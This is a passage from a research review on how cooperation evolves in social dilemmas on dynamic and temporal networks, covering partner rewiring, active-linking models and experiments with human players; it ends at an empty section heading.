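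Players can also copy how readily others rewire their links. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) found that competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race in how quickly players adjust their ties. According to Perc and Szolnoki, cooperation was highest when defectors changed partners often and cooperators kept theirs for as long as possible. Cooperators have good partnerships worth keeping, whereas a defector's partnerships rarely suit both players.

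### Distance, consent and cost

In these models, players can usually search for and link to new partners without losing payoff. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) studies a model in which searching far away reduces a player's payoff. Each player on a square lattice has four permanent neighbours and eight slightly more distant partners that it may replace. When it rewires, it drops the partner who has cooperated least often. Some players search only nearby and lose no payoff, while others search the whole lattice and have a one-time amount deducted for each new link. When players copy another player's strategy, they also copy its search range.

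When everybody searched only nearby, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed. A player could have at most 24 partners, so no large hubs formed. When everybody could search everywhere, cooperators attracted partners from the whole population and won. Cooperators also won when both types of search were present, and the network became a small world with nearly ten times the clustering of a random graph.

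Global search also benefits defectors, who can find new cooperators far away once they run out of cooperators nearby. Defectors who searched globally took over when rewiring was slow and the cost of helping was high, while cooperators who searched globally did best when rewiring was fast and the cost was low.

Total cooperation rose with better information, that is, a higher chance of finding a reputable partner. But cooperators who searched globally were most common when this chance was only about 15 per cent. At 50 per cent, they drove the defectors to extinction and then lost out to cooperators who searched nearby, because paying for distant partners gave no advantage once the defectors were gone. This result also depends on local players receiving distant links for free. In a variant where both partners had to agree and pay, searching nearby never won.

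Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, also required consent, and they charged players for keeping links as well. A player may cut any link alone, but both sides must agree to a new one. The number of links can therefore change. Keeping k partners costs an amount that rises with k, and a player drops a partner if

(cost of k partners) − (cost of k − 1 partners) > payoff from that partner.

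If the total cost of k partners is 0.1k², for example, the fifth partner adds 0.9 and the tenth adds 1.9. A cooperator that earns 1 from each cooperating partner would stop at five, and it would drop any partner from which it earned nothing. High costs make players selective and keep the network sparse.

Cooperation was highest where links were costly and friends of friends seldom became partners. On some fixed networks, by contrast, overlapping triangles help clusters of cooperators grow. Here, players who mostly meet friends of friends reinforce cooperation within their group but rarely spread it outside. Meeting strangers they know nothing about exposes cooperators to some exploitation but lets cooperation expand. Cooperation also tended to be more common in larger populations, whereas defectors usually gain as groups grow.

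### Memory, learning and adjustable links

More recent models relax the assumption that players are pure cooperators or defectors. Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, simulated 30 to 200 players for 300 rounds. Players remember how each partner has treated them, but don't know how it treated others. They cut links when they have more partners than they want, and are most likely to drop those who defected most often. Each link costs 2 per round, so a player nets 1 from mutual cooperation and loses 2 when exploited. The rule for cutting links therefore gives one defection the same weight as two acts of cooperation.

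In one model, a player's willingness to cooperate depends partly on a fixed trait, agreeableness, and partly on the partner's record. Populations whose members were willing to cooperate at first and then responded to their partners' records earned more, had less inequality and had fewer players with losses. When behaviour depended mostly on the trait, agreeable players did worse than others, presumably because they kept helping partners who exploited them. The gains come from retaliation as well as partner choice, so they cannot be attributed to rewiring alone.

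Players can also learn to rewire. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), they do so through Q-learning, estimating the long-run value of each action by trial and error. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) cites simulations in which players with no built-in rule for choosing partners learned to choose them in a similar way and came to cooperate.

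*Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, describes links between two networks, each with its own players. A linked player's payoff also depended on the other network. In one model, about half the population ended up linked, most of them cooperators, and cooperation survived in conditions where defectors would have taken over either network alone.

Links can also vary in strength. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and each link has a weight, which can stand for how often the two partners meet. The weight grows when the partners are more cooperative, so cooperative players gradually come to interact mostly with one another. The analysis focuses on networks that adjust much faster than strategies do, where equations for the whole population can replace step-by-step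 simulation.

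## When links change faster than strategies

Simulations of rewiring are hard to generalise from because links and strategies change together. The mathematics is much simpler if links change so fast that the network settles before anyone switches strategy. The population then behaves as if it were well mixed and playing a game with different payoffs.

### Active linking

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak derived this result in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), using a model in which links appear and disappear instead of moving from one partner to another. Two players without a link form one at a rate α_i α_j, where α_i and α_j measure how readily each player seeks new partners. A link breaks at a rate γ that depends on the strategies of the two players it connects.

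Consider all pairs made up of a cooperator and a defector, and let φ be the share of these pairs that currently have a link. New links appear among the pairs without one, and existing links break, so

dφ/dt = α_C α_D (1 − φ) − γ_CD φ.

The share stops changing when the two terms balance, at

φ_CD = α_C α_D / (α_C α_D + γ_CD).

The shares for two cooperators (φ_CC) and two defectors (φ_DD) follow in the same way. Each φ is also the fraction of time that any given pair of that type is linked.

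If strategies change slowly, a player collects payoffs from everyone else, but from each of them only while the two are linked, which is a fraction φ of the time. Each player's total is therefore the same as in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone, with every payoff multiplied by its φ.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and any two unlinked players form a link at rate 1. Links between two cooperators break at rate 1/9, links between two defectors at rate 1, and links between a cooperator and a defector at rate 7/3.

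| What happens | Original payoff | Share of time linked | Rescaled payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The rescaled game is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by matching the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 0.5. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2.7x and a defector earns 1.5x + 0.5(1 − x). The two are equal at x = 0.5/1.7, or about 29 per cent. Cooperation takes over if it starts above this share and dies out if it starts below.

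Fast linking can therefore protect existing cooperation, but it does not explain how cooperation begins, because a few cooperators among many defectors still earn less than the defectors do.

### Mixed links must be short-lived

Fast-changing links help cooperators only if mixed links exist for a smaller share of the time than links between cooperators. If all three types of link existed for the same share of the time, every payoff would shrink by the same factor and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, φ_CD must be below 0.54, which is 0.9 times R/T, so mixed links have to break nearly eight times as fast as links between cooperators.

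In the donation game the condition takes a simpler form. Let r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC, the proportion by which mixed links are rarer than links between cooperators. Full cooperation is stable if

r > c/b,

and cooperators win if their initial share exceeds (1 − r)c / [r(b − c)]. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping relatives can evolve if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. The links between defectors do not matter here, since defectors earn nothing from each other.

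Pacheco and colleagues suggest that links between a cooperator and a defector might be short-lived because a link's lifetime depends on what its two partners earn from it. If the lifetime is proportional to their average payoff, such a mixed link lasts half as long as a link between cooperators, and a link between defectors ends at once. Cooperation then requires b/c > 2 + θ, where θ is the rate at which links form multiplied by the lifetime of a link between cooperators. If any two cooperators are linked 90 per cent of the time, θ is 9 and the benefit must exceed 11 times the cost. Players who form links this readily soon reconnect to a defector they have just lost, because they don't remember former partners in this model.

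Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, found a similar result with a fixed number of links. Their model picks a random link and breaks it with a probability that depends on its type, then links one of the two players, chosen at random, to a random stranger. When the three types of link are in balance, the model in effect divides each payoff by the probability that the corresponding link breaks. Full cooperation is stable if mixed links are more than T/R times as likely to break as links between cooperators. With T = 5 and R = 3, this threshold is about 1.67, much lower than in the active-linking example. Active linking gives the same threshold when links are rare, because a broken link then seldom forms again soon.

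Their simulations agreed with the calculation when payoffs strongly influenced copying, but less well when the influence was weak. Cooperators also did better when links between defectors broke easily, even though this frees defectors to look for new cooperators. When mutual defection gives a positive payoff, as in the example above, each broken link also reduces defectors' income.

The calculation should hold only if links change much faster than strategies, but it held more widely in simulations by Pacheco and colleagues. They used 100 players, half of them cooperators, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. With the rates they chose, cooperators needed an initial share of roughly 35 to 37 per cent. The prediction held even when links and strategies changed on the same time scale. It failed only when linking was about ten times slower than strategy change. At a hundred times slower, cooperators lost,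 as they do on a fixed network linking everyone. One likely reason the prediction held so widely is that links between cooperators and defectors broke quickly, at a rate of 0.8, so the network needed little time to settle.

### Payoffs divided by the number of partners

Active linking also gives cooperators more partners. In the example with T = 5, if half the population cooperates, a cooperator has links to 60 per cent of the others at any moment and a defector to 40 per cent. This helps cooperators when players compare total payoffs. If players compared average payoffs per partner instead, defectors would do better whatever the share of cooperators. With half the population cooperating, a defector would earn 2.5 per partner and a cooperator 2.25.

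On fixed scale-free networks, dividing payoffs by the number of partners removes most of the advantage of hubs. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether this averaging also removes the advantage of active linking. They simulated 100 players with T = 1, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.5, using the same form of noisy imitation as most models discussed so far. Links formed less readily than in the original model, so the networks were sparser. Cooperation survived under averaged payoffs if linking was fast and enough players cooperated at the start, but it was slightly harder to maintain than under total payoffs.

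This differs from the example with T = 5 because Yoshino and Masuda's rates made links between cooperators almost seven times as common as mixed ones, compared with three times in the example. A cooperator's average payoff then exceeds a defector's when between about 17 and 64 per cent of players cooperate. With total payoffs, cooperators do better whenever they make up more than about 17.5 per cent of players. Under averaging, a defector among many cooperators has few partners, but almost all of them cooperate, so it averages close to T. This simple calculation ignores chance and the shape of the network, but it suggests that averaging lets cooperators survive and makes it difficult for them to eliminate the defectors.

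Yoshino and Masuda found that cooperation still emerged when some players were much more likely than others to form links, and when the initial network was a sparse random one. It also emerged under death–birth updating, but hardly under birth–death updating, which fails to support cooperation on fixed networks too.

In another test, links between cooperators broke more easily than links between defectors. Cooperation survived, but over a smaller range of conditions. The donation game formula explains why. Mixed links were still the most fragile of the three types, so r remained above c/b, but the initial share of cooperators needed under total payoffs rose from 17.5 to 71 per cent.

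### Partial cooperation

A similar analysis works for the model in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, where players can cooperate partially. When links adjust fast enough, the strength of each link equals the average of its two players' levels of cooperation. A link has strength 1 between two full cooperators, 0.5 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors. If every player is either a full cooperator or a full defector, this is active linking with r = 0.5. Cooperators then earn more than defectors if their share of the population exceeds c/(b − c), which is possible only if b > 2c.

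But players in this model do not switch strategies outright. Each one moves gradually towards the level of others, especially those who earn more, so the two groups approach each other and players end up comparing themselves with others who are only slightly different. Suppose everyone cooperates at level m and one player raises its level by a small amount d. Each of its links becomes stronger by d/2, and a full unit of link strength is worth (b − c)m. The player also pays an extra cd on every link, each of strength m. Its net gain per link is

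d·m·[(b − c)/2 − c],

which is positive only if b > 3c. Above this threshold, players who cooperate slightly more than the others earn more.

Without noise, the whole population converges on a single level of cooperation. The average level never falls if b is at least 3c and the initial share of full cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), which is 25 to 75 per cent when b = 5c. If the initial share is strictly inside this range, the final level approaches full cooperation as payoffs influence imitation more strongly. On a complete network with equal, fixed links, everyone receives the same benefits, so b makes no difference and the population ends up less cooperative.

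Small random changes in behaviour help cooperation on the fast network, because they let players discover levels of cooperation that nobody had at the start. In simulations with b at least 3c, players gathered around a level of 0.8, but on a complete network they gathered near zero. The proof that a steady distribution exists does not cover these simulations, because it requires a noise variance above 4 per unit of time and the simulations used 0.01.

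The linking rule also gives cooperators a large advantage from the start, because a link weakens automatically when one partner defects, whatever that partner wants. Perc and Szolnoki's objection to models in which only cooperators can choose their partners also applies here.

### Networks that change regardless of behaviour

Seasons, working hours and travel also change who meets whom, without favouring cooperators or defectors. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) found that these changes can make cooperation succeed on networks where it would otherwise fail, even though they might be expected to hurt it by breaking up clusters of cooperators.

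In the main example, the population is two communities joined by a single link. One community is a star, in which a hub is linked to all the other members, who have no links to one another. In the other, everyone is linked to everyone else. From time to time the two communities swap structures. Players use death–birth updating under weak selection. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

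If the network never changes and has 17 or more players, no benefit is large enough to meet this condition. With switching, cooperation succeeds in large populations if b/c exceeds 7, provided that each player updates once on average between switches. For two large communities of equal size, the critical ratio is

(t³ + 10t² + 26t + 19) / (t² + 4t + 3),

where t is the average number of updates per player between switches. It rises from 7 at t = 1 to about 16 at t = 10. If switches are so rare that one strategy usually wins before the next switch, cooperation fails again.

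Cooperators spread quickly in the star once its hub cooperates, because every other member can copy only the hub. In the dense community they decline, but more slowly. If the network is fixed, cooperators fill the star and then stop spreading, because the player who links them to the dense community is exposed to many defectors. Eventually a defector reaches the hub, and defection spreads through the star. Switching lets cooperators recover in the community that was dense before. They can take over both communities because they spread in the star faster than they decline in the dense community.

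In a network of 1,200 players with several star and dense communities, switching reduced the critical b/c from 188 to 3.5. The effect also appeared under birth–death updating and strong selection.

The benefit of switching networks depends on communities, however. When Su and colleagues switched the population between two random networks without communities, cooperation became harder than on either network alone. The star and the dense community keep the same members when they exchange structures, so cooperators' neighbors are still mostly players who copied them or one another. Switching between random networks replaces many of a player's partners with strangers.

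Alternating between a sparse and a dense network also hurt cooperation if neither had communities. Clusters of cooperators that formed while the network was sparse were vulnerable to defectors once it became dense. In the most extreme case, the critical b/c was about twice as high as when both networks had the same number of links.

### Games on recorded human contacts

Researchers have also simulated the game on records of when real people met. Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, used records from 100 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 78 people at a four-day conference. Mobile phones logged who was near whom at the university over about six months, and small devices did the same at the conference. The simulated players met in the recorded order, added up their payoffs over a fixed interval,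 and updated their strategies by noisy imitation before the next interval began.

In all the games Cardillo and colleagues tried, including the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, players cooperated less when they updated their strategies more often. With the university data, cooperation reached the level found on a static network of all recorded contacts only when players updated about once every two months. When the researchers shuffled the order of the contact records, updating about once a week was enough. Shuffling keeps the number of times each pair meets but removes the tendency of a meeting to continue from one record to the next.

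Within a short interval, the real contacts formed many small, separate groups whose membership changed slowly. A cooperator in such a group may have no other cooperator to earn from. Cardillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has no dilemma, where T = 0.9, R = 1, S = 0.2 and P = 0. Cooperating is the better reply to either strategy, and in a well-mixed population with equal numbers of both, cooperators average 0.6 and defectors 0.45. But if one cooperator and one defector meet only each other, the defector earns 0.9 and the cooperator 0.2, so the cooperator is likely to copy the defector. Cooperation reached the level of the static network when the interval was about long enough for the contacts to connect nearly everyone in one group.

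Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion using contact records from a conference, an office and two years at a French high school. They divided each record into windows of between 1 and 24 hours and built one network from the contacts in each window. Players played and updated their strategies for g rounds on each network before moving to the next. With the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was higher than on the static network over a broad range of g and at almost every temptation, and lower only when g was small.

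Cardillo and colleagues always changed the network after a single update, so a longer window only meant that each network contained more contacts. Li and colleagues held the window constant and varied the number of updates within it. In both studies, cooperation suffers when players update only once or a few times on each sparse network, because clusters have no time to form before the partners change. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with other games and update rules, including asynchronous updating.

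They also agree with Cardillo and colleagues that the timing of real contacts is bad for cooperators. People tend to have short bursts of contact followed by long gaps, and shuffling the times and partners of the contacts raised cooperation in nearly every case. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that "temporal burstiness" lowered the critical b/c by about 20 per cent, but they used the term for a whole network that alternated between periods of fast and slow switching. Clusters could form during the slow periods. In the recorded contacts, different people are active at different times, which makes it hard for a cluster to stay together.

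### When fast change helps and when it hurts

Under active linking, breaking mixed links directly creates assortment, meaning that cooperators have a larger share of cooperating partners than defectors do. Faster linking therefore helps cooperation, and clusters need no time to grow. When links change regardless of behaviour, assortment comes only from copying between neighbours. Fast changes destroy it unless the same players stay together, as in the star example.

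The harm done by fast switching also depends on which links change. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, kept the game partners fixed and changed only whom each player could observe and copy. On contact networks from an office, a high school and a village, this lowered the critical b/c compared with a fixed network. Even fast changes in the links for copying did not harm cooperation. When game partners also changed, fast switching could raise the critical ratio or leave cooperation at a disadvantage at any ratio.

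In the model with fixed game partners, the gain came from unequal access to information. On a small lattice with eight neighbours per player, the critical ratio was 20.44, and it did not change when every player could observe only four neighbours. It fell when some players could observe more neighbours than others while the average number observed stayed the same.

Unequal numbers of partners can help for another reason when the game and copying links change together. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, compared scale-free and random regular networks on which only some links were active at a time. When about 30 per cent of links were active, a single cooperator took over more easily on the scale-free network, because strategies settled faster on each uneven network before the next one replaced it. When 70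 per cent were active, it did so more easily on the regular network, as it does when all links are permanent. In records of real contacts, uneven networks likewise did better for short time windows and worse for long ones.

The order in which people meet also matters. *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (Meng, McAvoy and Li, 2024) models players whose game partners change but who can copy anyone they meet at any point in the sequence. The critical b/c is lower if players with few partners interact early and hubs interact late. In a 20-player network grown one player at a time, the early members became hubs. The critical b/c was just under 20 when players interacted in the order they had joined, and markedly lower when that order was reversed. Early meetings matter more because the calculation follows a single cooperator from the moment it appears, and its fate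 depends mostly on what happens soon afterwards. The advantage of late hubs therefore applies to a cooperator who appears at the start of the sequence.

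## Experiments with people on fixed and changing networks

The models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more and, where links can change, that they usually drop defectors. Several research groups have tested these assumptions by paying people to play the game on networks. Participants usually play through computers, without knowing who their neighbours are. In most designs, each person chooses once per round whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applies to all their neighbours. To test whether the network itself matters, researchers often add a comparison condition in which everyone's position changes after every round. Players have as many neighbours as on the fixed network, but clusters of cooperators cannot last.

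### Fixed networks that made no difference

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a four-by-four lattice with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each from their interaction, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with b/c = 3 and €0.10 added to every payoff. Players in 15 groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while those in the other ten got new neighbours every round.

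In both conditions, about 70 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then fell. The two conditions did not differ significantly in any round once the researchers corrected for having tested every round separately. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

Sixteen players may be too few for clusters to form. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore recruited 1,229 people, mostly school students in the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other outcomes paid nothing. This corresponds to a temptation of T = 1.43 in the one-parameter form. At that value, most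 players cooperated in Santos and Pacheco's simulations on scale-free networks.

The hubs made no difference to cooperation, which on both networks started near 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 and drifted down to about 30. Well-connected people did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, though there were too few hubs to measure this well. The same participants also played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was about 30 per cent from the start. That comparison is weaker than the one between the two networks, because by then the players had learned what to expect from each other.

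Two other experiments also found no gain in cooperation. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 people play a public goods game with their neighbours on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, to a random regular graph. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used a lattice with eight neighbours per player. Participants cooperated no more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones.

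### Rings on which the network helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most of these experiments had failed to satisfy the rule b/c > k, because the benefit was too small for the number of neighbours. For games that are not donation games, a general version of the rule replaces b/c with

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

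which equals b/c in a donation game. Rand and colleagues used it to compare the earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | b/c or its equivalent | Does it exceed k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes |

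They then ran two experiments of their own on rings. In the first, 109 students at Yale University played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight people. Each player had two neighbours (k = 2). Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 60, so b/c was 6. Cooperation held steady when positions were fixed and declined when they changed every round. In the second half of the game, cooperation was significantly higher on the fixed ring (P = 0.039).

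The second experiment recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Sessions had about 24 players and lasted 15 rounds, but players did not know how many rounds there would be. Rand and colleagues tried every combination of b/c = 2, 4 or 6 with k = 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, while in the other six it kept falling. Last-round cooperation was higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal (P = 0.034), so a large benefit alone was not enough. Reshuffling players' positions made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

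Cooperators clustered much as the models predict. Where b/c exceeded k, they had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) reports that fixed positions did not stabilise cooperation when language models replaced people in the ring design.

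Two experiments with people met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. One, by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, is the largest of all. Rand and colleagues object that it had only one run on each network and that its participants were school students, who may experiment more than adults. The other, by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel, used b/c = 5 with four neighbours, but its participants did not know the payoffs and had to learn them by trial and error. These explanations are reasonable, though they were proposed after the results were known, and nobody seems to have tested them by repeating the large experiment with adults.

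The rule may also have worked for a reason other than the one in its derivation. If b exceeds kc, a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour still earns more than zero, the payoff everyone gets under universal defection. At k = 2 and b/c = 6, cooperating costs 20 points and one cooperating neighbour returns 60. At k = 6 and the same ratio, cooperating costs 60 points, which one such neighbour only just covers. Rand and colleagues point out that people who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose points by it would therefore produce the same threshold without copying anybody.

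### Whether people copy neighbours who earn more

Traulsen and colleagues studied how people change strategy. At the start, 62 per cent of players' choices matched the rule of copying whoever had earned most, oneself included, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between two options. They fitted a model in which players choose at random with some probability and otherwise copy the best earner. The estimated share of random choices fell from about 76 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent by the end.

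Players often switched strategy even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Defectors surrounded by defectors started cooperating 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators started defecting 28 per cent of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. Players who only imitated their neighbours would never switch in these situations. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players with this much random switching, cooperation levels were almost the same on a fixed lattice and a reshuffled one.

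Earnings did matter somewhat in their data. Players were more likely to switch strategies the more their best-paid neighbour with the opposite strategy had earned, and defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no such effect, although their participants could see what each neighbour had earned per link. Participants' choices depended instead on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on what they had done themselves. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected mostly went on defecting whatever their neighbours did, and were if anything less likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators. Grujić and colleagues, who had seen this pattern in their 2010 experiment, call such players moody conditional cooperators. Some other participants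 nearly always cooperated, and a larger number nearly always defected.

This behaviour removes both steps by which clusters grow in the models. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster become more likely to defect when they see defectors next to them, even if their fellow cooperators are prospering. Defectors at the edge are not converted by the higher earnings of the cooperators beside them. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro and others put the observed mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody players into a model. The model predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population, and the large experiment then confirmed this.

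Two later papers support this reading. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the choices of Traulsen's 400 students in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and concluded that players updated their strategies in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews four experiments, each with at least 100 people on a fixed, sparse network, and finds no sign that participants imitated neighbours who did better.

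Rand and colleagues reply that participants in several earlier experiments could not see their neighbours' earnings, so they could not copy the most successful. Traulsen's and Gracia-Lázaro's students could see them, but people may still pay attention to earnings when cooperators visibly do well. Random switching also varied with the payoffs. On the rings, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1 per cent of the time if b/c was at most k, and only 5.1 per cent if it was larger. With a switching rate of 5.1 per cent, the theory requires b/c to exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, and all the combinations that succeeded met this stricter condition.

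People may learn from their own payoffs instead of imitating their neighbours. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several ways players might learn. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid off for them, produced moody conditional cooperation that lasted. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulates 100 such learners on fixed and reshuffled networks. When each player had two neighbours, the fixed network raised cooperation at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2, in line with the experiments. The higher cooperation on such a fixed network is therefore not evidence that people copy their neighbours.

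Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, combine individual and social learning. In their model a player sometimes copies its neighbours and sometimes tries the opposite strategy for a while, keeping it if it earns a higher payoff than the old one. Defecting looks good in a short trial because the neighbours have not yet reacted. In a longer trial some neighbours copy the new strategy, so a player tends to gain cooperating neighbours by trying cooperation and lose them by trying defection. Players who run longer trials are therefore more likely to end up cooperating.

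The model reproduces several findings that looked contradictory. Players switch from cooperation to defection more often when b/c is at most k than when it is larger, as on Rand's rings, and cooperators and defectors respond differently to their neighbours, as in moody conditional cooperation. Hou and colleagues also found that cooperation can succeed with four neighbours at a b/c below 2 if players who earn well seldom experiment and trials are very long. The match with the experiments is only qualitative. Laboratory participants all choose at once, whereas the model updates one player at a time, so trial length has no direct equivalent in rounds.

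### Giving people control over their links

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis let online participants change partners. Groups of about 20 people started on a network with a fifth of all possible links. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, so b/c was 2, too low for a fixed network to help cooperation. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

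Each group played under one of four conditions. In one, the links stayed fixed, and in another they changed at random every round. In the other two, the computer picked some of the pairs after each round, 10 per cent in the slow condition and 30 per cent in the fast one. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could make a link if there was none, or break it if there was one, without the other's consent.

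Cooperation declined over time in every condition except the fast one, where it remained high. People tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperating brought better partners. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when participants could break links after each round. Their participants mostly broke links with defectors, and clusters of mainly cooperators formed.

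The chance to attract partners seems to change how people react to those they already have. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data from the fixed, slow and fast conditions. With fixed or slowly changing links, both cooperation and defection spread from neighbour to neighbour. In the fast condition, defection still spread, but defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to win new partners, which gave them a reason to cooperate even among defectors. The contrast is not sharp, because over the whole game defectors in the fast condition were also more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperated.

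### Why cooperators kept their defecting partners

In these designs people could only decide about a partner whom the computer had picked. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which links to cut or propose. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds online, starting with five partners each. Everyone could see what all the others had done in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the version of the experiment, each player could change one, three or five links after every round, after every third round or only once, halfway through the game. Either partner could cut a link alone, but both had to agree to a new one.

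When players could change partners at least every three rounds, the cooperation level stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game. On fixed networks it declined steadily. Near the end, cooperation on the changing networks collapsed to the same low level as on the fixed ones, probably because a defector loses little if partners leave when few rounds remain.

Cooperators rarely used their power to cut links. Only 10 per cent of all changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of the links that defectors offered them. They were more likely to avoid new links with defectors than to end existing ones. Wang and colleagues traced this to the payoffs and ran a second set of games in which they changed two of them:

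| What happens on a link | Original points | Modified points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −5 |
| No link | 0 | 0 |

A player with one change to make can either add a partner or drop one. Under the original payoffs, a cooperator gains 4 points per round by adding a cooperating partner but saves only 1 by dropping a defector, so it makes sense to add the partner and keep the defector. Under the modified payoffs, dropping the defector saves 5 points and is the better choice. Defectors have no reason to cut any link under the original payoffs, because they earn a point from one another, but under the modified payoffs they lose a point and have a reason to cut those links too.

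On a fixed network, the new payoffs should have reduced cooperation. They double the advantage of defecting against a defector, from 2 points to 4, and barely raise the equivalent of b/c, from 2.2 to 2.4 with five neighbours. But when people can choose their links, it also matters whether a link earns them more than having none, which economists call the outside option. The outside option resembles the loner's income σ in the voluntary game, except that a player here can refuse one partner and keep playing with the rest.

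Tolerating defectors caused a second problem under the original payoffs. When players could make three or five link changes after every round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by round four. With five cooperating partners, a cooperator earns 20 points a round and a defector earns 35. With 23 cooperating partners, they earn 92 and 161, so the gain from defecting is more than four times as large. When a few defectors appeared late in such a game, cooperators mostly began to defect instead of cutting them off, and defection spread through the group.

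With the modified payoffs, 22 per cent of changes were deletions. Cooperation was higher at every speed of change and lasted longer. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation was above 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. Allowing each player 23 changes per round instead of five added little, so a shortage of opportunities had not kept cooperators from cutting links earlier. There is less evidence for the modified payoffs than for the original ones, with 12 games against 82, but the difference between the two sets is large.

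### How often links must change

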